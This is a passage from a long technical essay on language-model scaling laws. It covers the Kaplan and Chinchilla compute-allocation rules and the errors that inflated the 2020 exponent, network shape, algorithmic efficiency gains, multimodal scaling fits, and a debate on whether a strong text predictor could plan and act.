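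Habit also seems to have played a part. Given the two models' compute budgets, the 2020 rule called for about 30 percent more training tokens for Megatron-Turing NLG than for GPT-3, but it was trained on 10 percent fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the common figure of about 300 billion tokens both to the 2020 paper and to the example of GPT-3. These influences are hard to separate because the 2020 rule increases data so slowly that applying it carefully would have led to a similar model as copying GPT-3's token count. I don't think the record supports a stronger claim than that the laws gave developers who already wanted larger models a respectable reason not to collect more text.

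### The correction of March 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, estimated the best allocation in three ways.

First, they trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, with the learning rate schedule matched to each length. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded the size of the model with the lowest loss. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$, where $C$ is compute.

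Next, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. A model that is too small for its budget can't make good use of the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it, so the plot of final loss against size is U-shaped. They fitted a parabola to each plot and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. By this method, the best size grew with compute as $C^{0.49}$.

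Last, they fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss. As with the 2020 learning-curve equation, the loss for a fixed budget is lowest when the effects of a slightly larger model on the other two terms cancel, so $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. It follows that $N^{\alpha}$ must grow in proportion to $D^{\beta}$, and since $C = 6ND$,

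$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The fitted exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give $N \propto C^{0.46}$.

This third estimate was the weakest. For Gopher's budget it gave a model of 40 billion parameters, compared with 67 billion from the first method, and the stated range for its exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. The research institute Epoch AI later refitted the equation and reported errors in the original procedure. The refitted constants, as Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song give them in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put the exponent at 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

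The result also held on other text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the second method on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that about 20 tokens per parameter was close to best on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. However, Porian and colleagues mention one group that found a higher ratio best for its models, and another whose exponent rose to 0.58 on one dataset.

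DeepMind then compared its new rule with the 2020 rule in two tests. For a budget of $10^{21}$ operations, about 12 PF-days, the 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.7 billion parameters and the new rule gave 2.9 billion. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The larger test compared Chinchilla with Gopher. Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

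Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. A panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's results were published.

Chinchilla was an imperfect test of allocation. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter adjustments) and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and these changes alone lowered the loss in a smaller model. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged this problem for the loss comparisons. They had only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, the smaller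 experiments supported the same conclusion, and the new optimizer does not explain their results because they compared models trained in the same way.

The equation gives a rough estimate of how much compute the mistake wasted. With Epoch AI's constants, a model with GPT-3's compute, split according to the 2022 rule, has about the same predicted loss as Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest model of the period, which used 2.7 times as much compute. The comparison is only approximate because the real models used different text and vocabularies, but it suggests that most of the extra compute made up for a poor allocation.

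After March 2022, developers who wanted a larger model with a better allocation of compute also had to find a larger dataset, which was difficult. By the first method's estimates, a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens and 12 times GPT-3's compute, and a model with a trillion parameters needed 21 trillion tokens.

### Why was the 2020 exponent too high?

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed OpenAI's different allocation of compute to its fixed learning rate schedule, which inflated the losses measured partway through a run. Their experiments confirmed that a schedule more than 25 percent too long makes the final loss noticeably worse. This does not show that the schedule changed the allocation, because a similar increase in loss for every candidate model would leave the best size for each budget the same. The exponent relating the best size to the budget changes only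 if the error affects some sizes or budgets more than others.

Pearce and Song looked instead at OpenAI's decision to leave embeddings out of its parameter count. From the dimensions of DeepMind's models, they found that the total count $N_T$ is related to the count without embeddings, $N$, by approximately

$$N_T = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}.$$

By this formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside its embeddings has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million has 122 million. The count without embeddings grows 100-fold, while the total grows only 21-fold. So if the best total size grows as the square root of compute, the best size without embeddings must appear to grow faster, at least among small models.

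To see how much faster, Pearce and Song used the 2022 equation to simulate training curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. They then left out the embeddings and fitted a power law, as OpenAI had done. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's, close to the 0.73 OpenAI had published. An equation that implies parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate can therefore produce the 2020 result when the models are small and their embeddings aren't counted.

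They also trained five real models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Using several schedules per model instead of one, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implied that it should fall. However, these models were tiny and used a context of only 16 tokens.

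Porian and colleagues worked at a scale much closer to OpenAI's, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected features of the set-up one after another, in more than 900 training runs. They trained on OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's original text, and RefinedWeb, a larger collection of web pages. The table gives the exponent in $N \propto C^a$ after each change.

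| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer and batch size instead, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer and the embeddings out of its compute estimate. In the reproduction, the layer accounted for about 10 percent of total compute in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Pearce and Song had found essentially the same error, and both studies identify it as the largest single cause.

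The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero so that early updates do not destabilize the model. OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. For small compute budgets, that was at least as long as the entire best run, so small models had to process extra text to finish it. Larger budgets were not affected in this way. As a result, the best amount of text appeared to grow very slowly with compute, and nearly all the benefit of extra compute seemed to come from larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of model parameters.

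The third problem was the batch size. With batches of 524,288 tokens, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred updates, probably too few to train well. OpenAI knew this and corrected for it afterwards with a formula, which lowered its exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. The correction seems to have worked, because Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept their tuned batch sizes but reintroduced the other two errors. The published exponent was therefore too high mainly because of the uncounted last layer and the long warm-up.

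Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed learning rate decay as the cause, but it made little difference to the allocation. Decay lowers the loss, more so in larger runs, but the researchers reached the 2022 exponent with a learning rate that never decayed. I take this as good evidence against schedules as the main explanation, particularly because Pearce and Song reached the same conclusion independently. The remaining disagreement is about the warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not examine, so the larger study is more convincing on that point.

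All these errors shrink as models grow. The last layer takes up a negligible share of the computation, a fixed warm-up takes up a small share of the run, and results depend less on careful tuning. OpenAI's mistake was therefore mostly to fit a trend to small models and extend it to large ones. The fit still looked excellent. In the reproduction, even with every error in place, a straight line on log-log axes accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the best model size.

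### Training past both rules

Developers soon trained small models on far more text than the 2022 Chinchilla rule called for. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives two examples from that year. OLMo-7B trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times as many as the rule called for. Meta's Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion, or 214 per parameter, more than 10 times the 2022 figure. For Llama 3 70B's compute, the 2022 rule gives about 230 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens, while the 2020 rule gives about 2.8 trillion parameters and 340 billion tokens.

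These developers did not discover that the 2022 rule was wrong. They were solving a different problem. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many people to use a model also has to pay for running it. Each token costs about $2N$ operations to process after training, so if users process $T$ tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is roughly

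$$C_{\text{total}} = 6ND + 2NT.$$

Training on more text increases only the compute used for training, while a smaller model takes less compute both to train and to run. The more a developer expects a model to be used, the more compute they can save by choosing a smaller model and training it for longer.

The 2022 equation, with Epoch AI's constants, gives Llama 3 70B the same predicted loss as a model of 174 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The larger model would take about 42 percent less compute to train but 2.5 times as much to run. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall once users had processed about 13 trillion tokens, slightly less than it was trained on. The constants come from other models and other text, so the true figure could be quite different, but a widely used model could plausibly pass it. A smaller model also needs less memory, which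 matters to people who run it on their own machines.

Under the 2020 rule, the ideal model was so large that one small enough to save much on running costs seemed bound to perform much worse. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and performed better, and shrinking the model further from there raised the loss only slightly.

Loss is harder to predict for models trained so far from the best ratio of tokens to parameters, because most scaling experiments concentrate on runs near it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas only to runs with one ratio and used them to predict the loss at other ratios. The 2020 formula for loss as a function of model size and data accounted for about half of the variation in those losses, and the 2022 formula for 78 percent. Developers who plan to train a small model on a lot of text therefore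 need test runs at similarly high ratios.

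## Does the shape of the network matter?

The allocation rules of 2020 and 2022 describe a model by one number, its parameter count, but two Transformers with the same count can have very different shapes. A Transformer passes an internal state for each token through a stack of layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of values in each state. Within a layer, several attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a fixed parameter count, the depth, width, number of attention heads and size of the feed-forward network had little effect on the loss within wide limits. However, their comparison with an older kind of network shows that a network's design does matter.

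### Same size, different shapes

The formula $12nd^2$ gives a model's size from its depth $n$ and width $d$, so a model with a quarter of the layers needs twice the width to stay the same size. When the OpenAI team changed the depth, it adjusted the width to keep the size roughly constant. It also adjusted the width when it varied the size of the feed-forward network. The number of heads was easier to test because changing it doesn't affect the parameter count. Where sizes still differed slightly, the team used its parameter law to correct for the difference.

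The loss varied by only a few percent across network shapes. The ratio of width to depth could change 40-fold with little effect. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of GPT-2, OpenAI's largest model of 2019. The team suggested that a deep Transformer might work like an ensemble of shallower ones, as other researchers had proposed for image networks, but did not test the idea.

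The pattern appears only if the parameter count excludes embeddings. In these models, the embeddings for vocabulary and position take up about 51,000 parameters per unit of width, whatever the depth. A network with 2 layers of width 512 and one with 8 layers of width 256 each have 6.3 million other parameters, but embeddings add 26 million to the first and 13 million to the second. If shape doesn't matter, the two should have about the same loss, yet by total count the shallow network is 70 percent larger. Depth therefore seems to matter a great deal on a plot of loss against total parameters. Without the embeddings, networks of different depths fell on a single line. Excluding embeddings also later helped to distort the allocation rule.

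### What a few percent costs

Loss falls so slowly with compute that small differences are expensive. With the 2020 compute exponent of 0.050, making up for a loss that is 1 percent too high takes

$$1.01^{1/0.050} \approx 1.22$$

times as much compute, or 22 percent more. For the 3 percent gap between the 6-layer and 48-layer networks, the same formula gives about 80 percent more. A forecaster who wants to know roughly where the loss will be can ignore an error of that size. A developer paying for the training run can't.

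However, the network's shape also affects how fast the hardware runs. Each layer has to wait for the one before it, so spreading a deep network over many processors means running them as a pipeline, which eventually requires larger batches. A wide layer can be split among processors that work at the same time, an advantage Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. By their figures, a shape that raises the loss by 1 percent is worth choosing if it makes the hardware more than 22 percent faster.

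### Where the trend breaks down

Networks with a single layer or an extreme ratio of depth to width did clearly worse than the trend. The most extreme billion-parameter shape in the study had 207 layers of width 768. The switch from one layer to two appears as a lump in the plot of loss against compute, at about $10^{-5}$ PF-days. The team left one-layer models out of its fits.

The comparison with LSTMs matters more. OpenAI's LSTMs carry forward only a running summary of the earlier text, and their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the Transformers' predictions kept improving through all 1,024.

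OpenAI also tried recurrent Transformers, which reuse the same parameters in successive layers. These did slightly better than ordinary Transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse for the same compute. Parameter count is therefore a good guide to loss among ordinary Transformers, but not across designs that use their parameters differently.

### Three readings

Engineers took the shape result to mean they could choose whatever dimensions suited their hardware. Advocates of scaling took it as support for the view that size matters more than ingenuity, which later became part of the scaling hypothesis. To forecasters, it seemed to justify extending the curves without guessing what new designs researchers would invent. The comparisons among Transformers are enough to support the engineers' reading. The other two readings also assume that design in general matters little,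 and the LSTM experiment gave no reason to believe that.

### Is there a best ratio of depth to width?

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) re-examined OpenAI's plot and noticed that networks of up to six layers benefited from depth. The benefit seemed to disappear only in the curve that combined all the deeper networks. They proposed that extra layers help until the network is too narrow to use them.

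Their argument uses a measure called separation rank. If the input tokens are split into two groups, the network's output can be written as a sum of products, each multiplying a function of one group by a function of the other. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. A network with a rank of one can't represent how the two groups depend on each other, and a higher rank allows more complicated dependencies. The group analysed a simplified Transformer containing only attention, without the usual nonlinear functions. Up to a depth of $\log_3 d$, where $d$ is the network's width, the logarithm of the rank grows exponentially with depth, so a shallower network would need to be enormously wider to match a deeper one. Beyond that depth, the logarithm grows roughly in proportion to depth times width, and adding layers is no longer clearly better than widening them.

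The group then trained ordinary Transformers of 6 to 48 layers, with up to about 600 million parameters. It used a vocabulary of only 2,000 tokens to keep the embeddings small. Each depth worked best in its own range of sizes, and a network could be too deep as well as too shallow, which the theory had not predicted. The best width grew exponentially with depth, as expected:

$$\ln d = 5.04 + 0.0555\,n$$

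In the theory, the width should triple with each additional layer, but in this fit it triples only about every 20 layers. The experiments therefore support the theory's prediction that width should grow exponentially with depth, but not the rate it predicts.

The table compares the shapes OpenAI used for some of its GPT-3 models with those that Levine and colleagues recommended.

| Parameters | Layers and width used | Layers and width recommended |
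|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 × 768 | 23 × 555 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 × 2,560 | 47 × 2,110 |
| 13 billion | 40 × 5,140 | 60 × 4,200 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 |
| 1 trillion | none | 95 × 30,100 |

By this analysis, the smaller models were too shallow and the largest was too deep. The last two rows extrapolate a long way, since GPT-3 is about 300 times larger than the largest network in the experiments. For GPT-3, the change would raise the ratio of width to depth only from 128 to 169, well within the range in which OpenAI had seen little effect. In practice, the two analyses disagree about how to scale models up, since Kaplan and colleagues thought the ratio should stay roughly fixed, whereas the ratio recommended here rises from 24 in the first row to 317 in the last.

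AI21 Labs applied the analysis to Jurassic-1 in 2021, giving the model 76 layers, 20 fewer than the slightly smaller GPT-3. Using fewer layers also suited the hardware better.

More recent experiments have not produced an agreed rule. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 configurations with between 300,000 and 50 million parameters and found that the best depth grew roughly as $N^{0.46}$. At these sizes, the new rule is not far from the earlier fit. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the best depth by 2.9 under the new rule and, starting from 9 million parameters, by about 2.3 under the earlier one. But from 50 million parameters to the size of GPT-3, the new rule multiplies the best depth by 43 and the earlier one by only about 4, so the best shape is much harder to extrapolate than the loss.

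*Gemstones*, a 2025 paper by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, introduced 22 models made for questions like this. The models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072, and the team trained each on 350 billion tokens. For the same number of arithmetic operations, deeper models reached a lower loss and made fewer errors on benchmarks. But they took significantly longer to train with the usual open-source software for splitting a model among processors. The best shape therefore depends on whether a developer wants to reduce the number of operations or the training time.

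McLeish and colleagues call earlier work "somewhat inconclusive". Google's Gemma team found that a deeper model with 9 billion parameters consistently beat a wider one, but another group reported diminishing benefits from depth in models under 400 million. McLeish and colleagues also plotted width against depth for well-known industrial models and found that most lie near a single line. Developers have apparently made little use of the freedom to vary shape that the 2020 result gave them. Scaling studies mostly follow the same line, so their equations describe what happens when models grow in the usual proportions.

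These disagreements are compatible with a small effect on the loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) fits the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs with separate terms for width, depth and data. Suppose, for illustration, that the width term is inversely proportional to width and the depth term to depth. For a fixed parameter count, the width term is then twice the depth term at the best shape. Doubling the depth from there, and narrowing the network to compensate, raises the sum of the two terms by only 11 percent. The total loss rises by a much smaller percentage, because most of it comes from the unpredictability of text and the limited amount of training data. A best shape can therefore exist and still be hard to find, since missing its depth by a factor of two changes the loss so little.

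### Shape and fine-tuning

The 2020 experiments measured only how well models predicted text. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) asked whether shape matters once a model has been fine-tuned for particular tasks. They trained more than 200 configurations of Google's T5, ranging from 5 million to 30 billion parameters. T5 is a Transformer with one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. They pre-trained the models on web text, then fine-tuned them on 17 language-understanding tasks.

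As OpenAI had found, the pre-training loss followed size and hardly depended on shape, but the task scores followed size much less closely. The table shows three standard T5 models, each with a smaller and deeper alternative. The layer counts are for each of the two stacks, and the score is an average over three groups of tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Pre-training loss (nats) | Score after fine-tuning |
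|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 12 layers | 223 million | 1.752 | 79.16 |
| Small, deepened to 24 layers | 193 million | 1.783 | 79.92 |
| XL, 24 layers | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.38 |
| Large, deepened to 36 layers | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.27 |
| XXL, 24 layers | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 85.20 |
| XL, deepened to 32 layers | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.42 |

In every pair, the deeper model has fewer parameters and a higher loss but a better score. Tay and colleagues therefore recommended adding layers before enlarging anything else, up to about 32 to 36 layers, where the benefit levelled off. They acknowledged that this advice holds only within hardware limits, because layers must run in sequence.

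The larger models in the table exaggerate the effect. T5's developers made XL and XXL by keeping the depth and width of Large and expanding mainly the feed-forward networks, whose inner size in XXL is 64 times the model's width instead of the usual four. The most striking results therefore come from comparing ordinary shapes with very lopsided ones. Tay and colleagues also tested the 24-layer alternative to Base on 12 further tasks. It matched or beat Base on 11, but never by as much as a full point. They accepted that size matters more than shape over a wide enough range of sizes. Their warning applied to choosing between models of similar size, which is the choice developers usually face.

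Other studies found that shape affected loss and task scores in similar ways. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) notes that the Berkeley group behind *Train Large, Then Compress* had found little effect of shape on models that fill in missing words. Shape made little difference to either their loss or their accuracy after fine-tuning on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the Gemstones models, which predict the next token as GPT-3 does, depth improved both loss and benchmark results. The split that Tay and colleagues found between loss and task scores may therefore be specific to fine-tuned T5 models, particularly the lopsided ones. It is still a good reason not to choose a shape by pre-training loss alone.

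### How much progress came from architecture?

Changes to the network's design had already saved a lot of compute by 2020. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which OpenAI published four months after the scaling laws, discusses evidence that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware in several fields of computing. It also estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years.

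*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed accounting of efficiency gains in language models. An earlier study had estimated that improved methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, the team removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes to components and training methods saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, since multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the LSTM predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

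The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At 4.4 nats, it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two curves have different exponents. If the reducible loss falls as $C^{-a}$ for the old design and $C^{-b}$ for the new one, the factor saved grows as

$$C^{\,b/a-1}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the new design. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. This was approximately the case when the team compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked the main refinements made since 2017.

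An extrapolation to the compute budgets of 2023 puts the compute saving from replacing LSTMs with Transformers at a factor of 352. The correction to the allocation rule contributes a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements in the calculation contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a saving of about 3,360, of which the Transformer accounts for 72 percent on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny run of $10^{16}$ operations, all the improvements together might save only a factor of 20.

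These figures are rough. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in either exponent would change the factor of 352 considerably. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The total still falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training text. They cite a September 2026 podcast episode by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data", as a sign that this omission could matter. They also did not test training models to reason at length, which has contributed much of the progress since 2023.

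Even so, the results count against the idea that size matters more than ingenuity. The largest efficiency gain in the calculation came from a new architecture, and that gain grew so large only because developers kept spending more on compute. The OpenAI result holds among Transformers, where years of refinements lowered the curve without making it noticeably steeper.

By the same extrapolation, a forecaster who had extended the LSTM curve to 2023 would have overestimated the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of several hundred. Extending the Transformer curve worked better because no comparable change of architecture followed in those years, but forecasters could not have learned that from the curve. A new design may also look unremarkable in small experiments if its advantage grows with scale.

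Forecasts that treat better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on compute have a related problem. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers what this could mean if AI systems take over AI research. In the usual model, better algorithms raise capabilities immediately, whatever the amount of compute. In the extreme alternative that the paper considers, better algorithms help only where there is enough compute to exploit them, so even a sudden leap in algorithms would have a limited effect until developers had built more machines.

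## Did the same curves hold for images, video and mathematics?

The January laws came from models trained on text, so they might have reflected something peculiar to language. Henighan and colleagues then trained Transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. The loss fell along a smooth curve in every case, but the exponents differed, and the team had to add a constant to the formula.

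### Turning pictures and problems into tokens

A Transformer predicts sequences, so the team had to turn each kind of data into a sequence. It shrank about 100 million web photographs to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels and listed the red, green and blue values of each pixel, row by row. Each value, from 0 to 255, was one token, so a 32×32 image became 3,072 tokens. For video, a separate network compressed each frame into 256 tokens, and the Transformer predicted sequences of 16 frames. For captioned pictures, the team combined a 32×32 image with up to 128 tokens of text, in either order. For mathematics, a program generated problems in areas such as algebra, calculus and probability. Each character was one token, and only the characters of the answer counted towards the model's loss.

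The image, video and mathematics models ranged from about 12,000 to 3 billion parameters, although the team did not train the largest size in every domain. The caption models had between 98,000 and 680 million parameters. The team reused the GPT-3 results for language.

The January fits had no floor. The loss on small images clearly levelled off, so the October formula has one:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

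Here $x$ is model size or compute, and $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss. The table gives some of the fits, where $N$ is the number of non-embedding parameters.

| Data | Loss in nats per token | Exponent for compute | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 | $3.12 + (80/N)^{0.24}$ | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32×32 | $2.20 + (63/N)^{0.13}$ | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | $1.01 + (37{,}000/N)^{0.24}$ | 0.14 | 0.71 |
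| Mathematics, harder problems | $0.28 + (11{,}000/N)^{0.16}$ | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Language | $(1.47 \times 10^{14}/N)^{0.070}$ | 0.048 | 0.73 |

The language exponents in the table are too small to compare with the others, because the language fit has no constant. The table is therefore not good evidence that models improve much more slowly on language than on anything else. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that adding a constant would nearly double the October figure of 0.070.

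An average can hide different trends, so the OpenAI team also tracked the loss on a thousand individual images. The loss on nearly all of them followed the same kind of curve.

Some patterns found in text did not hold for images or mathematics. The best networks for both were much deeper and narrower, with a ratio of width to depth of about 5, at most a tenth of the best ratio for language. In text and video, the loss on each token falls as a power law as the model sees more of the sequence, but in images it is highest for the first pixels and those near the centre, presumably because photographers put their subjects there.

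### Does the constant measure the data's entropy?

The new formula resembles a standard result in information theory. If $P$ is the true distribution of the data and $Q$ is the model's, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{1}{Q(x)}\right] = S(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The first part, $S(P)$, is the entropy of the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and is zero only when the two match. Henighan and colleagues equated the constant with the entropy and the falling term with the divergence. This is correct only if an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data and compute would match the true distribution exactly, which they had to assume.

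For 8×8 images, the smallest tested, the fitted curve gives a model with a billion parameters a reducible loss of about 0.02 nats per token. That is roughly 4 nats per image, compared with an entropy of about 600 nats. The team concluded that such models may be nearly perfect at predicting images of this size.

That conclusion requires a very accurate value for the constant. The team estimated the entropy at 602 nats per image from the trend with compute, and at 599 from the trend with dataset size, which it measured while investigating a contradiction between its laws. The two estimates differ by only half a percent, and the team reasonably took this as a sign that the method works. But the difference of 3 nats is almost as large as the error supposedly left in the best models.

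Larger images are much harder to model. A billion-parameter model still has a reducible loss of about 360 nats on a 32×32 image. By the compute law, reducing this to 1 nat would take $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ PF-days, more than $10^{22}$ times the compute of GPT-3. As the team pointed out, practical work doesn't require a perfect model of every pixel.

Mathematics is hard to reconcile with the entropy reading. A problem determines its answer, so the entropy should be zero, as the team acknowledged. Yet the fitted constant is 0.28 nats when model size varies and 0.14 when compute varies. Part of the reason may be that the test problems were harder than the training problems, so even a perfect model of the training data could get them wrong. It is safer to treat the constant as the limit for a particular kind of network, training method and dataset. The true entropy may be lower than that limit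 but not higher.

### The common exponent for model size

The team was most surprised by how little the best model size $N$ depended on the kind of data. In every domain, $N$ grew roughly as $C^{0.7}$ for a compute budget $C$, with fitted exponents from 0.64 to 0.75. This implied that the amount of training data should grow only as about $N^{0.4}$, much as the January paper had found for text.

The agreement between domains on an exponent near 0.7 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because all the experiments shared the long fixed warm-up and the uncounted last layer, the two main faults that had inflated the exponent for language. The uncounted layer should matter less for pixels, which have only 256 possible values, than for text with its large vocabulary. The October team also skipped the batch-size correction that had lowered the January exponent. The later corrections came from experiments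 on text and code, so they do not show what the right exponent for images or video would be.

### Captions, harder problems and classification

The team used the captioned pictures to ask whether a picture is worth a thousand words. It measured how much better a model predicted a caption when given the picture than when given a blank one. The difference estimates the mutual information between picture and caption, which is how much one reveals about the other. For the largest models it was about 8 nats. Their loss was about 3.4 nats per word of caption, so a picture was worth two or three words.

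The pictures were only thumbnails, and many captions had little to do with them. The models had never seen blank pictures or captions, so the team trained them briefly on a mixture that included some before measuring the mutual information. Without this step, the estimate was about twice as high. Mutual information grew only with the logarithm of model size. The largest models that generated pictures from captions used about 10 percent of the information in the text, and by the fitted trend, reaching 20 percent would take about 3 trillion parameters.

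The mathematics experiment tested whether larger models generalise better to problems harder than those they trained on. The team set the problem generator to difficulty levels 3 to 10 for training and tested the models on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only as much as their better performance on the training problems would predict. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well at every level. The team left two types of probability problem out of this analysis because the models did consistently badly on them.

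For the third experiment, the team fine-tuned models trained to predict the pixels of 32×32 images to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. As the models grew, the loss and the error rate on this task both fell along a straight power law, even at sizes where the loss on predicting pixels had nearly levelled off. Models trained only to classify began to overfit at much smaller sizes. Hernandez and colleagues later saw a similar contrast when they moved models from English to code.

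Henighan and colleagues inferred that a lot of meaning lies in the "last few bits" of the loss. The fitted curve helps explain this. Between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the total loss on 32×32 images falls by only about 4 percent, from 2.41 to 2.32 nats per token, but the reducible part, which is all that a model can learn to remove, falls by 45 percent. A large improvement can therefore look small on a plot of total loss. How much of that improvement is useful depends on the task, and this was a single task with very small images.

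### Would a human-level predictor plan and act?

Many forecasters and AI safety researchers took the October paper as evidence that GPT-3 had not been a fluke. One blogger, who had already written about the January paper, concluded that the laws reflect something more fundamental than the statistics of text. This is a fair reading of the shape of the curves, but not of the exponents, which varied a lot even when the same photographs were used at different sizes.

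A forecaster then asked where human performance would lie on the new graphs, which the paper did not show. If people's loss is above the fitted constant, a large enough model should overtake them, provided the curve continues. If it is below, the constant can't be the entropy and must reflect a limit of the models. The question is hard even to pose for pixels, because people do not normally assign probabilities to 256 shades of red. For text, the question led to an online argument about what a human-level predictor could do.

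Both sides agreed that predicting text as well as a person is not the same as being as capable as a person. One participant expected a gap between the two, so that a future "GPT-6" might write fluently but be unable to manage a long plan or discover new kinds of action, much like an articulate person with amnesia. In this participant's view, people find this hard to imagine because language and purposeful action have always gone together in humans. Adding a program that searches through possible moves, as Go programs do, would not help much, because Go has a small, fixed set of moves, while a real-world plan may run for decades and involve options that nobody has listed. Building a planner for such a world would be at least as hard as building the language model.

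The forecaster thought a good predictor would supply most of what an agent needs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go and chess program, combines a search with a network that estimates the chance of winning, so a system that combined a search with a strong language model might also be able to pursue goals. Developers could also retrain the predictor as an agent. Even if neither approach worked, the predictor might automate so many jobs that the profits would pay for developing whatever was missing. The sceptic agreed that such a model could transform the economy, but thought its effect would likely be closer to that of nuclear power than to a new industrial revolution.

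OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI system must explore unfamiliar turn-based environments and work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The model worked out the rules of each environment and invented a shorthand for tracking its situation and planning its moves.

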